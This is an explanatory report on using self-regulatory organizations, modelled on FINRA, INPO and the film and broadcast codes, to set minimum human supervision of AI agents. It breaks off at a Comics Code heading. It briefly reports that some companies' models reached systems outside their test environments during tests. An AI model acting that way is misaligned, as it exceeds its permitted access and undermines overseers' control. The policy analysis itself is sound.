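# Self-regulatory organizations as a model for minimum human supervision of AI agents

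## What is a self-regulatory organization, and what does it mean to supervise an AI agent?

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. In the United States, the modern form dates from the New Deal of the 1930s. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Futures Association does the same for futures and derivatives firms, under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability rules for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

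In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposed a similar body for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Such a body could have a narrower job: to set the minimum human supervision that every company must keep over its AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves) and penalize companies that fall short. Whether an SRO could do this depends on what SROs can do and what supervising an agent involves.

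### The parts of an SRO

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, defined audited self-regulation in *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994). Under this arrangement, Congress or an agency delegates the power to implement and enforce the law to a private organization. The self-regulation is "audited" because the agency keeps "powers of independent action and review".

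An SRO's power comes mostly from compulsory membership. A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so expulsion ends its business. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (Hammond, 2016) describes SROs as gatekeepers for this reason, but adds that expulsion only hurts a firm that has no other market to move to. The U.S. Code requires a securities association to admit any registered broker or dealer unless the law supplies a ground for refusal, such as a disqualifying record. Without this rule, members could shut out their competitors.

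An SRO's members also fund it. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and, by Thomas's account, nearly matches the SEC's. This saves taxpayers money and frees the SRO from government pay scales. The regulated firms both fund their regulator and help to run it, which Hammond calls "an intentional design choice".

Committees inside the SRO draft its rules and a board votes on them, but most new rules take effect only after the supervising agency approves them. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and must approve the rule if it is consistent with securities law. The SEC can also add to an SRO's rules or delete from them on its own initiative. Not every supervising agency has that power, and Hammond says courts and scholars often overlook this difference.

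SRO staff then examine the members' operations and investigate suspected violations. A securities association can censure or fine a member, limit its activities, suspend it, or expel it, and can bar individuals from the industry. A member that loses its case can appeal within the SRO, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. The SEC may reduce or cancel a penalty that it finds excessive. The SRO cannot challenge that change in court, because only the person subject to a decision may do so.

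The agency can also discipline the SRO itself, which distinguishes an SRO from a club with strict rules. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC may suspend or revoke an SRO's registration if the SRO fails, without reasonable justification, to enforce its rules, and it may remove the officers responsible. However, Hammond found that supervising agencies mostly defer to their SROs and that courts then defer to the agencies.

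### From company pledge to government rule

SROs sit towards the strict end of a range of arrangements, if we rank them by what a firm loses when it ignores the rules. A company that breaks its own pledge loses some reputation. Thomas gives the example of the AI developer Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new model releases, citing its competitors' pace. A company that breaks a trade association's code also faces the disapproval of its peers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes one such code from China, where a coalition of major developers committed to showing users the full chain of an agent's actions and flagging critical operations.

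Contracts can have more force, even without government help, when a company controls access to customers and makes its rules a condition of entry, as payment-card networks do with merchants. Huawei does something similar for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system. Its listing rules forbid an agent to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a process, because the user would then be unable to exit. At the far end of the range, governments write the rules themselves. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them.

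| Form | Who writes the rules | What a firm risks by ignoring them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The firm itself | Reputation | Anthropic's former guarantee for new models |
| Trade-association code | Firms jointly | Standing among peers | Agent security commitments of China's AI Industry Development Alliance |
| Contract-based scheme | The company that controls a gateway | Access to that gateway | Huawei's listing rules for agents |
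| Supervised SRO | An industry body, with an agency's approval | Fines, suspension, exclusion from the industry | FINRA, under the SEC |
| Direct government regulation | Legislature or agency | Legal penalties | EU AI Act, Article 14 |

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they appear in the table. The EU AI Act leaves much technical detail to private standards bodies, which, Thomas points out, consist mostly of industry participants. These bodies are not SROs, because they write standards but cannot enforce them. The American nuclear industry is harder to classify. After the Three Mile Island accident, it set up a self-regulator that no agency supervises, although a government commission regulates the power plants directly.

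### Agents, developers and deployers

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with limited human input. A simple chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can send an email, change a database or spend money itself. Bengio and colleagues use a four-part model of what an agent does (perception, planning, memory and execution) and attribute the added danger to execution, because people have fewer chances to step in before an error does harm when a system acts by itself.

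Two kinds of company share responsibility for an agent. The developer, such as an AI laboratory that sells access to its model, builds the AI model. The deployer, such as a wholesaler that uses an agent to pay its bills, puts an agent built on that model to work. Often a third company, a software company, turns the laboratory's model into a finished product for the deployer. Bengio and colleagues count this "agent developer" separately and give it the task of building the pause mechanisms and screens that a human reviewer needs. The deployer's task is to choose which actions need which kind of supervision. Neither can do the other's task, because the wholesaler cannot approve payments if the software never pauses for approval, and the software company does not know which of the wholesaler's suppliers are genuine.

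In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the burden of supervision now falls almost entirely on individual users, whose AI products come with instructions to check for mistakes but not the means to do so. They want developers to build interfaces that help people keep track of what an agent is doing, and deployers to train and rotate the people who watch. This division of duties matters for an SRO because its rules bind only its members. Thomas's proposed SRO would have perhaps a dozen members, all leading developers, and the employee who checks the wholesaler's payments works for none of them.

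### Three forms of human supervision

The usual phrase for supervision is "human in the loop", but it is too broad to use in a rule. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven roles that it can describe, from setting the goal to investigating an incident. Human supervision here means a named person's duty and power to approve, watch, stop or review what an agent does. It takes three forms, depending on whether the person is involved before, during or after the agent's action.

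People also shape an agent's behaviour before it starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use coding agents, found them setting limits on an agent in advance and drafting plans with it. Such preparation may prevent more errors than any later check. But the people preparing an agent don't see the particular action that goes wrong, so preparation cannot replace supervision.

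The wholesaler's agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and pays it from the company's bank account. Suppose an invoice arrives in the name of a long-standing supplier but lists a new account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice.

If the company requires approval before the action, the agent prepares the payment and waits. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then proceeds as the reviewer directs. The accounts manager sees the new number and checks it with the supplier by telephone. If the agent made an irreversible payment before asking, the request would be what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls "notification rather than control". But a manager who gets two hundred requests a day will probably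 stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue".

Under live monitoring, the agent pays invoices without pausing while the manager watches a running list and can stop everything. She looks for anything odd, such as nine transfers to one new account within a minute, rather than judging each payment. Her stop button has to work independently of the agent, and Bengio and colleagues call for shutdown mechanisms that an agent cannot tamper with. She also has to react in time, but all nine transfers might clear first. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to the difficulty of overseeing agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. She would probably miss the fraud in this example, a single payment to a changed account.

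With review afterwards, the manager compares a sample of the week's payments with the purchase orders and the bank statement on Friday. She finds that the agent paid one invoice twice, asks for a refund and has the fault corrected. This takes little work, can be done without hurry, and is good enough for a duplicate payment to an honest supplier, but it will not recover money from a fraudster. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) includes financial transactions among the irreversible actions for which later review is insufficient by itself, if the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Few stolen invoice payments would meet that legal test, but for them too, later review comes too late to prevent the loss.

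A sensible company would mix the three. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logs and later checks for low-risk steps, and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. The wholesaler could let the agent pay small sums to known accounts, subject to the Friday check, and require approval whenever the account number changes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes suspending only the steps that depend on a held action, so the agent could go on to the next supplier while one payment awaits approval.

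Bengio and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic of how people supervise agents when they can choose where to direct their attention. These suggest that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt them more often. Bengio and colleagues interpret this as users changing how they supervise as they gain experience. That seems plausible, but we can't tell from the number of interruptions whether users stopped the right actions.

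### A minimum, as distinct from best practice

Supervision costs money, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that it reduces the autonomy for which companies buy agents. A wholesaler that lets an agent pay bills without human approval needs fewer staff than a rival that requires approval. A minimum standard sets the least supervision that every firm must provide, so no firm can gain an advantage by skipping it. Firms remain free to follow best practice, which is what the most careful firms do.

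FERC had to decide how demanding a minimum standard for the power grid should be, and NERC reprints the result in *FERC's Criteria for Approving Reliability Standards (from Order 672)*. A standard does not have to be the best available method regardless of cost, but it cannot merely reflect the least effective practice in the industry, the "lowest common denominator", if that practice does not adequately protect the grid. The drafters may take a firm's size into account, but a small owner still has to bear the cost of every standard that applies to it. Each standard must also state clearly who has to comply and include an objective measure of whether they have.

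Thomas would go beyond a minimum and have regulators identify and enforce best practices against catastrophic risks. That may be reasonable for a dozen very rich developers, but it is harder to see how it would work for every company that uses an agent in its accounts department. Best practice for the wholesaler might include rotating its reviewers and testing them with planted errors. A minimum might be a single rule that no payment goes to a changed bank account without a recorded decision by a named employee. An examiner could check compliance from the bank statement and the log of decisions, which nobody could do with a duty to "maintain meaningful human oversight".

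A rule that is easy to check may also be easy to satisfy without really supervising anything. A manager who clicks "approve" two hundred times without reading has complied with the one-sentence rule. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that evaluators should measure whether reviewers detect problems and how well they intervene, not just whether an approval button exists. Detection and quality of intervention are much harder to write into a binding standard.

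ACUS's survey of audited self-regulation in the United States found that effective programs typically had an organized and expert industry with a motive to comply, clear rules that could be applied objectively, and an agency with enough expertise to audit the work. Every program that the government had ended or never put into effect lacked at least one of these. For AI in the United States, Thomas finds an industry forum without compulsory membership and proposes that Congress create the supervising agency. Even if Congress supplied both compulsory membership and an agency, an SRO would still need a minimum standard of human supervision for AI agents that an examiner can verify and that a tired manager cannot meet by clicking "approve" without reviewing the agent's work.

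## Why do voluntary pledges weaken under competition?

A binding minimum would be unnecessary if companies kept up human supervision by choice. Many AI companies have promised to be careful, but a company that pays for supervision shares the benefit with rivals that don't. A small numerical example shows how this can lead companies to break a promise that each wants the others to keep.

### Five firms and one promise

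Suppose five firms have promised that employees will review what their AI agents do. Each firm can save 10 by cutting that review, but each cut causes harm of 20, perhaps because customers who lose money to one firm's agent stop trusting all five firms' agents. The five firms share the harm equally, so each bears 4.

If only one of the five firms cuts supervision, it saves 10 and bears 4 of the resulting harm, so it gains 6. The other four lose 4 each. Every firm has the same incentive, because cutting saves it 10 and adds 4 to the harm it bears, whatever the others do. But if all five cut, each saves 10 and bears 20 of harm, which leaves it 10 worse off than if they had all kept the pledge.

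| Firms that cut review | Result for a firm that cuts | Result for a firm that keeps review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +6 | −4 |
| 2 | +2 | −8 |
| 3 | −2 | −12 |
| 4 | −6 | −16 |
| 5 | −10 | – |

In the bottom row, no firm can reduce its loss by acting alone. If one of the five restores review while the others don't, its loss grows from 10 to 16.

A fine makes review worthwhile for a firm only if the fine times the chance of detection exceeds 6. The fine must therefore be more than 60 if inspectors catch one in ten cuts to review, or more than 12 if they catch half. Damage to a firm's reputation can work like a fine, but only if outsiders learn of the cut, and a customer can't see whether a manager read the payment she approved.

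The result assumes that the firms choose only once. If they chose every year and could see each other's cuts, four of them could threaten to cut their reviews if the fifth did. If the fifth cut anyway, it would gain 6 once and lose 10 every year afterwards. The result also assumes that no firm is so large that it bears more than half of the harm, since such a firm would keep its review even if no other firm did.

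The example also puts all the harm on the firms. If three quarters of it fell on the public, each firm would bear only 1 from each cut, and each would be 5 better off after all five had cut. They would then have no common interest in keeping the promise, so a club of firms would have no reason to enforce it.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry ran something close to this experiment. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a voluntary code called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The code listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members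 called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced pollution without penalties for members that fell short. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care at any given time.

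Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. Economists call this adverse selection, in which a scheme that doesn't screen its members attracts those with the most to hide. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but this result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore wary of saying that the program did harm, and more confident that it did no good. They also acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

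This fits the example's prediction that firms shirk when nobody can punish them. But King and Lenox did not measure competition. They describe membership as a "smoke screen" that makes clean and dirty firms look alike, which would benefit a dirty firm even if it had no rivals. They also did not find that, over time, dirty firms rushed to join or clean ones left. Responsible Care seems to have been weak from the start rather than weakened by competition.

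Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later objected that the stricter test by King and Lenox depended on the few plants that had changed status and on poor data about output. They tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between the firms that join and those that don't, using information about each company's other plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for instance, might push its owner to join without directly changing pollution at the same owner's plant in Louisiana. In their final estimates, which cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program. That is a large effect, since average pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year. The estimate assumes that sister plants don't affect each other's pollution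 in other ways, such as by sharing cleaner technology.

The association responded to its critics by changing the program. A representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security program with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other plants before and after the certification requirement, using 821 plants, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either. These results suggest that the lack of inspections was not the only problem.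 In terms of the five-firm example, the auditors may have raised the chance of detection while the fine stayed close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that expulsion matters more. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a comparison of four trade-association programs, with a sample of over 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox suggests that expulsion explains the difference, but four programs are too few to confirm it. Expulsion is also a limited punishment, because a firm can leave a voluntary program and keep selling chemicals.

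### What held the nuclear industry together

The usual counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's self-regulator, created after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

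INPO relies on peer review. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities, and a manager can't easily fool a visitor who runs the same kind of plant elsewhere. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported 104 reactors on 66 sites at the time, each inspected every 24 months. An inspection takes five to six weeks. The team spends two weeks on data from the plant before it arrives and two weeks on site, according to the commission's description, quoted on the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes (2011).

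A poor INPO rating also costs a utility money. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a utility pays for poor practice every year, even if it has had no accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses the plants, stands behind both. Its published agreement with INPO leaves the NRC's powers intact. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order.

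The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the NRC's power could matter. In 1985, after criticism from INPO and action by the NRC, the plant's owner drew up an improvement program. The owner reported, in a document that the NRC keeps, that some of the old problems persisted and that both bodies found new ones in mid-1986. It then drew up a second, larger program. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both working reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room despite two years of expert criticism.

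INPO's record looks good, although the best-known figures come from INPO itself. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, an INPO speaker said that a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible power in the 1980s and about 91% by the time he spoke. The average reactor had also gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. The NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement INPO caused.

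King and Lenox summarize a study of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who noted that few companies were involved, that regulation reduced economic competition between them, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Each of these conditions changes a number in the five-firm example. A utility with its own territory won few customers by skimping on safety, so it gained little from doing so. Long inspections raised the chance of detection, and closing a reactor amounted to a very large fine. The firms also bore more of the harm themselves, because another accident could have turned the public against every reactor. The commission on the oil spill, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, wrote that an industry's reputation and perhaps its viability "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members".

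AI developers share that last feature to some extent, but they compete for the same customers, and no American agency licenses their models as the NRC licenses reactors. Voluntary codes in film and comics lasted for decades without a licensing agency's inspectors, so the comparison with INPO doesn't settle what will happen to the AI companies' promises.

### The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Fifteen companies signed that year and Apple followed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was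 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero, and it might have good reasons for secrecy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. They also found much of the commitments' wording too vague to show what would count as compliance. They took no earlier measurement, so their study can't show that the companies' efforts declined. Vague promises, secrecy and the lack of any monitoring explain the low scores at least as well as competition does.

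The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had the six highest scores. Their position resembles that of large chemical companies such as Dow and DuPont, which Lenox counts as "leaders" because they had so much to lose from the industry's bad name. A famous company suffers more than an equal share of the harm from that bad name, so it has more reason to keep a promise that others break.

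At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. During 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such a policy. Eight of the 20 signatories had still not published one, even though publication is easy to check. It is much harder to check in advance whether a company would stop work at its threshold, and each company had chosen its own.

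### OpenAI and Anthropic revise their promises

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which sets the safeguards for its most capable models, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer, to avoid a race to the bottom.

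OpenAI's reason is that the rival's release would already have raised the risk for everybody. The five-firm example instead assumes that every cut does the same harm of 20. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second model that offers the same help may do little further damage. This could be true of some dangers, such as instructions that anyone can copy once they are out. The argument is less convincing for agents that act, because a second company's unsupervised agent makes its own payments and mistakes whatever the first company's agent has done.

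The condition that OpenAI stay more protective also sets only a low minimum for its safeguards, because that minimum depends on the least careful rival. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards towards that rival's level while truthfully saying that they were still more protective. The clause permits OpenAI to do this, but it isn't evidence that the company has. It does show that OpenAI expected competition to make its promises harder to keep.

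Anthropic's revision went further. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company committed to pause training more powerful models if it could not provide adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that guarantee with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised regular public reports on its models' risks.

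Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is almost the same as the five-firm problem, except that the careful firm might lose influence as well as money. Anthropic also said that some of the strictest safeguards were very hard to achieve without industry-wide coordination.

Anthropic's other reasons had less to do with rivals. Tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, a problem that a company with no rivals would also have had. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would encourage governments to impose similar rules on everyone, but it found the political climate increasingly hostile to regulation. Competition explains why Anthropic would not bear the burden alone, but the difficulty of testing better explains why it wanted looser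 thresholds.

A company's stated reasons are also weak evidence of its motives, because a firm that just wanted to drop an expensive promise would blame its rivals too. One test is whether the firm would accept a rule that bound everyone. In the example, all five firms should welcome an effective penalty, since it would spare each of them a loss of 10. A firm that cites competition but opposes any binding rule may expect most of the harm to fall on other people, or may distrust whoever would write the rule.

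### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed a two-page agreement on what Trump now calls "super intelligence". Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

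Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps that the accord asks of companies at the frontier of AI:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
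3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The point about hacking responds to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside the test environment during tests. It makes the accord more relevant to the supervision of agents than the earlier pledges were, but none of the four steps requires a named person to approve, watch or stop what an agent does.

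The accord has no penalty and names no enforcer. Before its release, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). But the accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". He suggested a committee of about ten people to monitor the effort and said he would choose someone in the coming days to oversee the agreement. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

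The Associated Press reported both support for the accord and criticism of it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change to the competitive race between developers, which he blamed for unsafe decisions.

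Pascal's criticism matches the five-firm example, in which good intentions don't change what a firm gains by cutting. The 2023 commitments did little to raise the chance of detection, but the accord's outside auditors could raise it. However, the signatories were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, so an audit at one of them is not by itself evidence that the accord changed anything. The auditor also reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord gives the auditor nobody else to tell if the board ignores the warnings. INPO, by contrast, could take a bad report to an agency with the power to close the plant.

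## What ended the voluntary codes in film, broadcasting and comics?

Hollywood followed a strict code of its own for about twenty years, and most comics publishers followed theirs for longer, even though no American agency could close a film studio or a comics publisher the way the NRC could close a reactor. They complied because cinemas and magazine wholesalers refused to handle work without a seal of approval. Television stations also had a seal, but few viewers noticed it.

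Competition, a common explanation for the end of these codes, played a part in film and comics, but mainly after new ways to reach the public had opened. In television, an antitrust suit ended the code while most stations still subscribed to it.

### Hollywood's Production Code

In 1930 the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, the trade association of the big studios, adopted the Production Code, which restricted what films could show, including nudity, profanity, drugs and sympathy for criminals. Studios often ignored it for the first four years, because the Depression had reduced cinema audiences and films about sex and gangsters sold tickets. A studio that disliked a reviewer's decision could appeal to a jury of producers from other studios, who had reason to be lenient because they might soon need the same leniency for their own films.

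In July 1934 the association opened a stricter office, the Production Code Administration. Members agreed not to release or show any film without the office's seal, and faced a $25,000 fine if they did. Being shut out of the members' cinemas was probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. By the mid-1940s the five largest studios had a stake in only about 17% of American cinemas, but these included at least 70% of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. An expensive film could hardly recover its costs without them. In terms of the five-firm example, losing access to these cinemas was equivalent to a very large fine with almost certain detection, since anyone could see whether a film carried the seal.

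We can't separate the effect of the seal on the studios' behaviour after July 1934 from that of a Catholic boycott. The code and the studios were much the same before and after that date, so neither is likely to explain the change. But in the same year Catholic bishops founded the Legion of Decency and urged some twenty million Catholics to avoid offensive films. The boycott may have given the studios a reason to police one another, which they could do through the cinemas.

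The studios lost their cinemas through an antitrust case unrelated to the code. In the Paramount case of 1948, the Supreme Court upheld findings that the major studios had conspired to fix ticket prices and restrain trade. Over the next decade or so, settlements and court orders made the five largest studios sell their cinemas. The new owners could book any film that would fill seats, which they badly needed to do because television was taking their audience.

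A second Supreme Court decision weakened the studios' motive for keeping the code. New York's censors had withdrawn permission to show Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle* as "sacrilegious". In the Burstyn case of 1952, the Court ruled that the First Amendment protects films. The ruling restricted governments and didn't affect the association's private code directly. But the studios had adopted the code partly to keep government censors away, and those censors were now much less of a threat.

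The next year Otto Preminger made *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy that treated seduction too lightly for the code office. United Artists, which owned no cinemas, released it without a seal, and enough cinemas took it to make it a hit. Preminger and United Artists did the same in 1955 with *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, and the association relaxed its ban on depicting drugs a year later. In 1966 even MGM, one of the five, released *Blow-Up* without a seal through a subsidiary.

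In November 1968 the association replaced the code with ratings, which classify films by the age of the audience. The ratings are also voluntary, and most American cinemas still refuse unrated films even though the old studios' monopoly ended long ago. So a seal can work without studio-owned cinemas if independent owners find it useful. The old code's seal became less useful to them because it kept every film fit for children when their adult customers wanted something else.

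### The broadcasters' codes

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the trade association of American radio and television stations, ran a television code from 1952 and an older one for radio. Both covered program content as well as advertising. The table gives the television code's limits from 1981 on advertising and other non-program material, in minutes per hour, as reprinted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982).

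| Time of broadcast | Network affiliates | Independent stations |
|---|---|---|
| Prime time (at least three evening hours) | 9½, plus ½ for promotions if needed | 14 |
| Children's programs, weekends | 9½ | 9½ |
| Children's programs, weekdays | 12 | 12 |
| All other times | 16 | 16 |

An inspector could check these limits from a station's program log. According to the federal judge Harold Greene in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), the NAB did so at random, for one or two five-day periods a year, on an annual budget of about $770,000. A station that broke the rules persistently, deliberately or grossly could lose the right to display the NAB's seal, but it kept its licence, its programs and its advertisers.

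In 1959 the NAB tried to stop stations from advertising Preparation H, a haemorrhoid treatment. In April it withdrew its seal from eight stations, and WMTW-TV in Maine, a station that defied the ban, publicly resigned from the association, as the trade newsletter Television Digest reported in *TV Code Showdown*. Thirteen more stations then lost their seals. In *More teeth for the tv code*, the trade columnist McMillin admired the NAB's courage but doubted that the public would care, because few people had ever seen the seal on screen.

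Competition did push some stations out. Television Digest's *Code Recruits Enlist* (1959) reported in November that two subscribers had resigned for "economic" reasons, explaining that their markets were so thin that they had to take nearly any business that came. But 15 stations had just joined, bringing the total to 282 of the 560 on the air. The discovery that popular quiz shows were rigged had made broadcasters afraid of government regulation. A few months later, the trade magazine Broadcasting (1960) put the number of subscribers at a record 378.

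Subscriptions to the radio code also rose, from 1,190 stations to a peak of 1,460 by December 1961. Broadcasting's *NAB radio code board vetoes changes* (1961) reported this peak, along with heavy pressure from influential stations to relax the limits, which the board refused to do. These numbers show only that stations joined, not that they complied, and the same report mentioned subscribers with repeated violations. Still, if competition had been steadily destroying the codes, we would expect stations to leave.

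Stations did not leave the television code in large numbers later either. In 1978 subscribers made up over 65% of commercial stations and accounted for an estimated 85% of viewing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1979) said that more than 93% of network affiliates in the fifty largest markets subscribed.

With such a weak penalty, something else must have kept stations in the code, and the three national networks were a large part of it. Affiliates had contracts to broadcast the advertisements in network programs, so once the networks accepted the code's limits, much of the evening schedule followed them. The NAB told another agency that national advertisers needed code-compliant commercials to get onto the networks. Many stations that had never subscribed also kept to the rules.

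Stations also needed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to renew their licences. The FCC had no formal role in the code, but it commented favourably on stations that kept to the time limits, and it twice declined to write its own rules because it thought the code was working. Anyone who left the code had to consider how the FCC might respond.

The limits could also raise broadcasters' revenue, because scarce advertising time sells at a higher price. In 1963 the code's staff wrote that a proposed cut in prime-time advertising offered "obvious revenue opportunities for all". NAB officials swore that they had only wanted to protect viewers from too many commercials. They may have been sincere, but cartels also work by restricting every competitor's output, and the Justice Department sued in June 1979.

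In March 1982 Greene struck down outright a rule that, with a few exceptions, allowed only one product in any commercial shorter than 60 seconds. A company with two products to promote had to buy a full minute even if 30 seconds would do, which could cost over $100,000 more on a popular network program. He sent the limits on advertising time and interruptions to trial to determine whether they raised prices.

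The NAB had argued that its code was voluntary and served the public. Greene rejected both defences. He treated the code as an agreement between competitors because subscribers had agreed to obey it and the NAB monitored them. He also held that only Congress could decide that the public interest outweighed competition. A private AI body would face the same obstacle unless Congress acted.

The trial never took place because the NAB agreed in July to cancel all the advertising rules that the government had challenged. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the settlement in November and barred the NAB for ten years from even suggesting limits on advertising time, though each broadcaster could still set its own. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) noted that the settlement left the rest of the television code alone, but the NAB had dropped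 that too by 1983.

The government had predicted that competition for viewers would limit advertising at least as well as the code. But by the early 2000s, some network programs carried more than 20 minutes of non-program material an hour, above the code's most generous limit. This suggests that the code had limited advertising, although cable television and other changes had transformed the market by then.

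### The Comics Code

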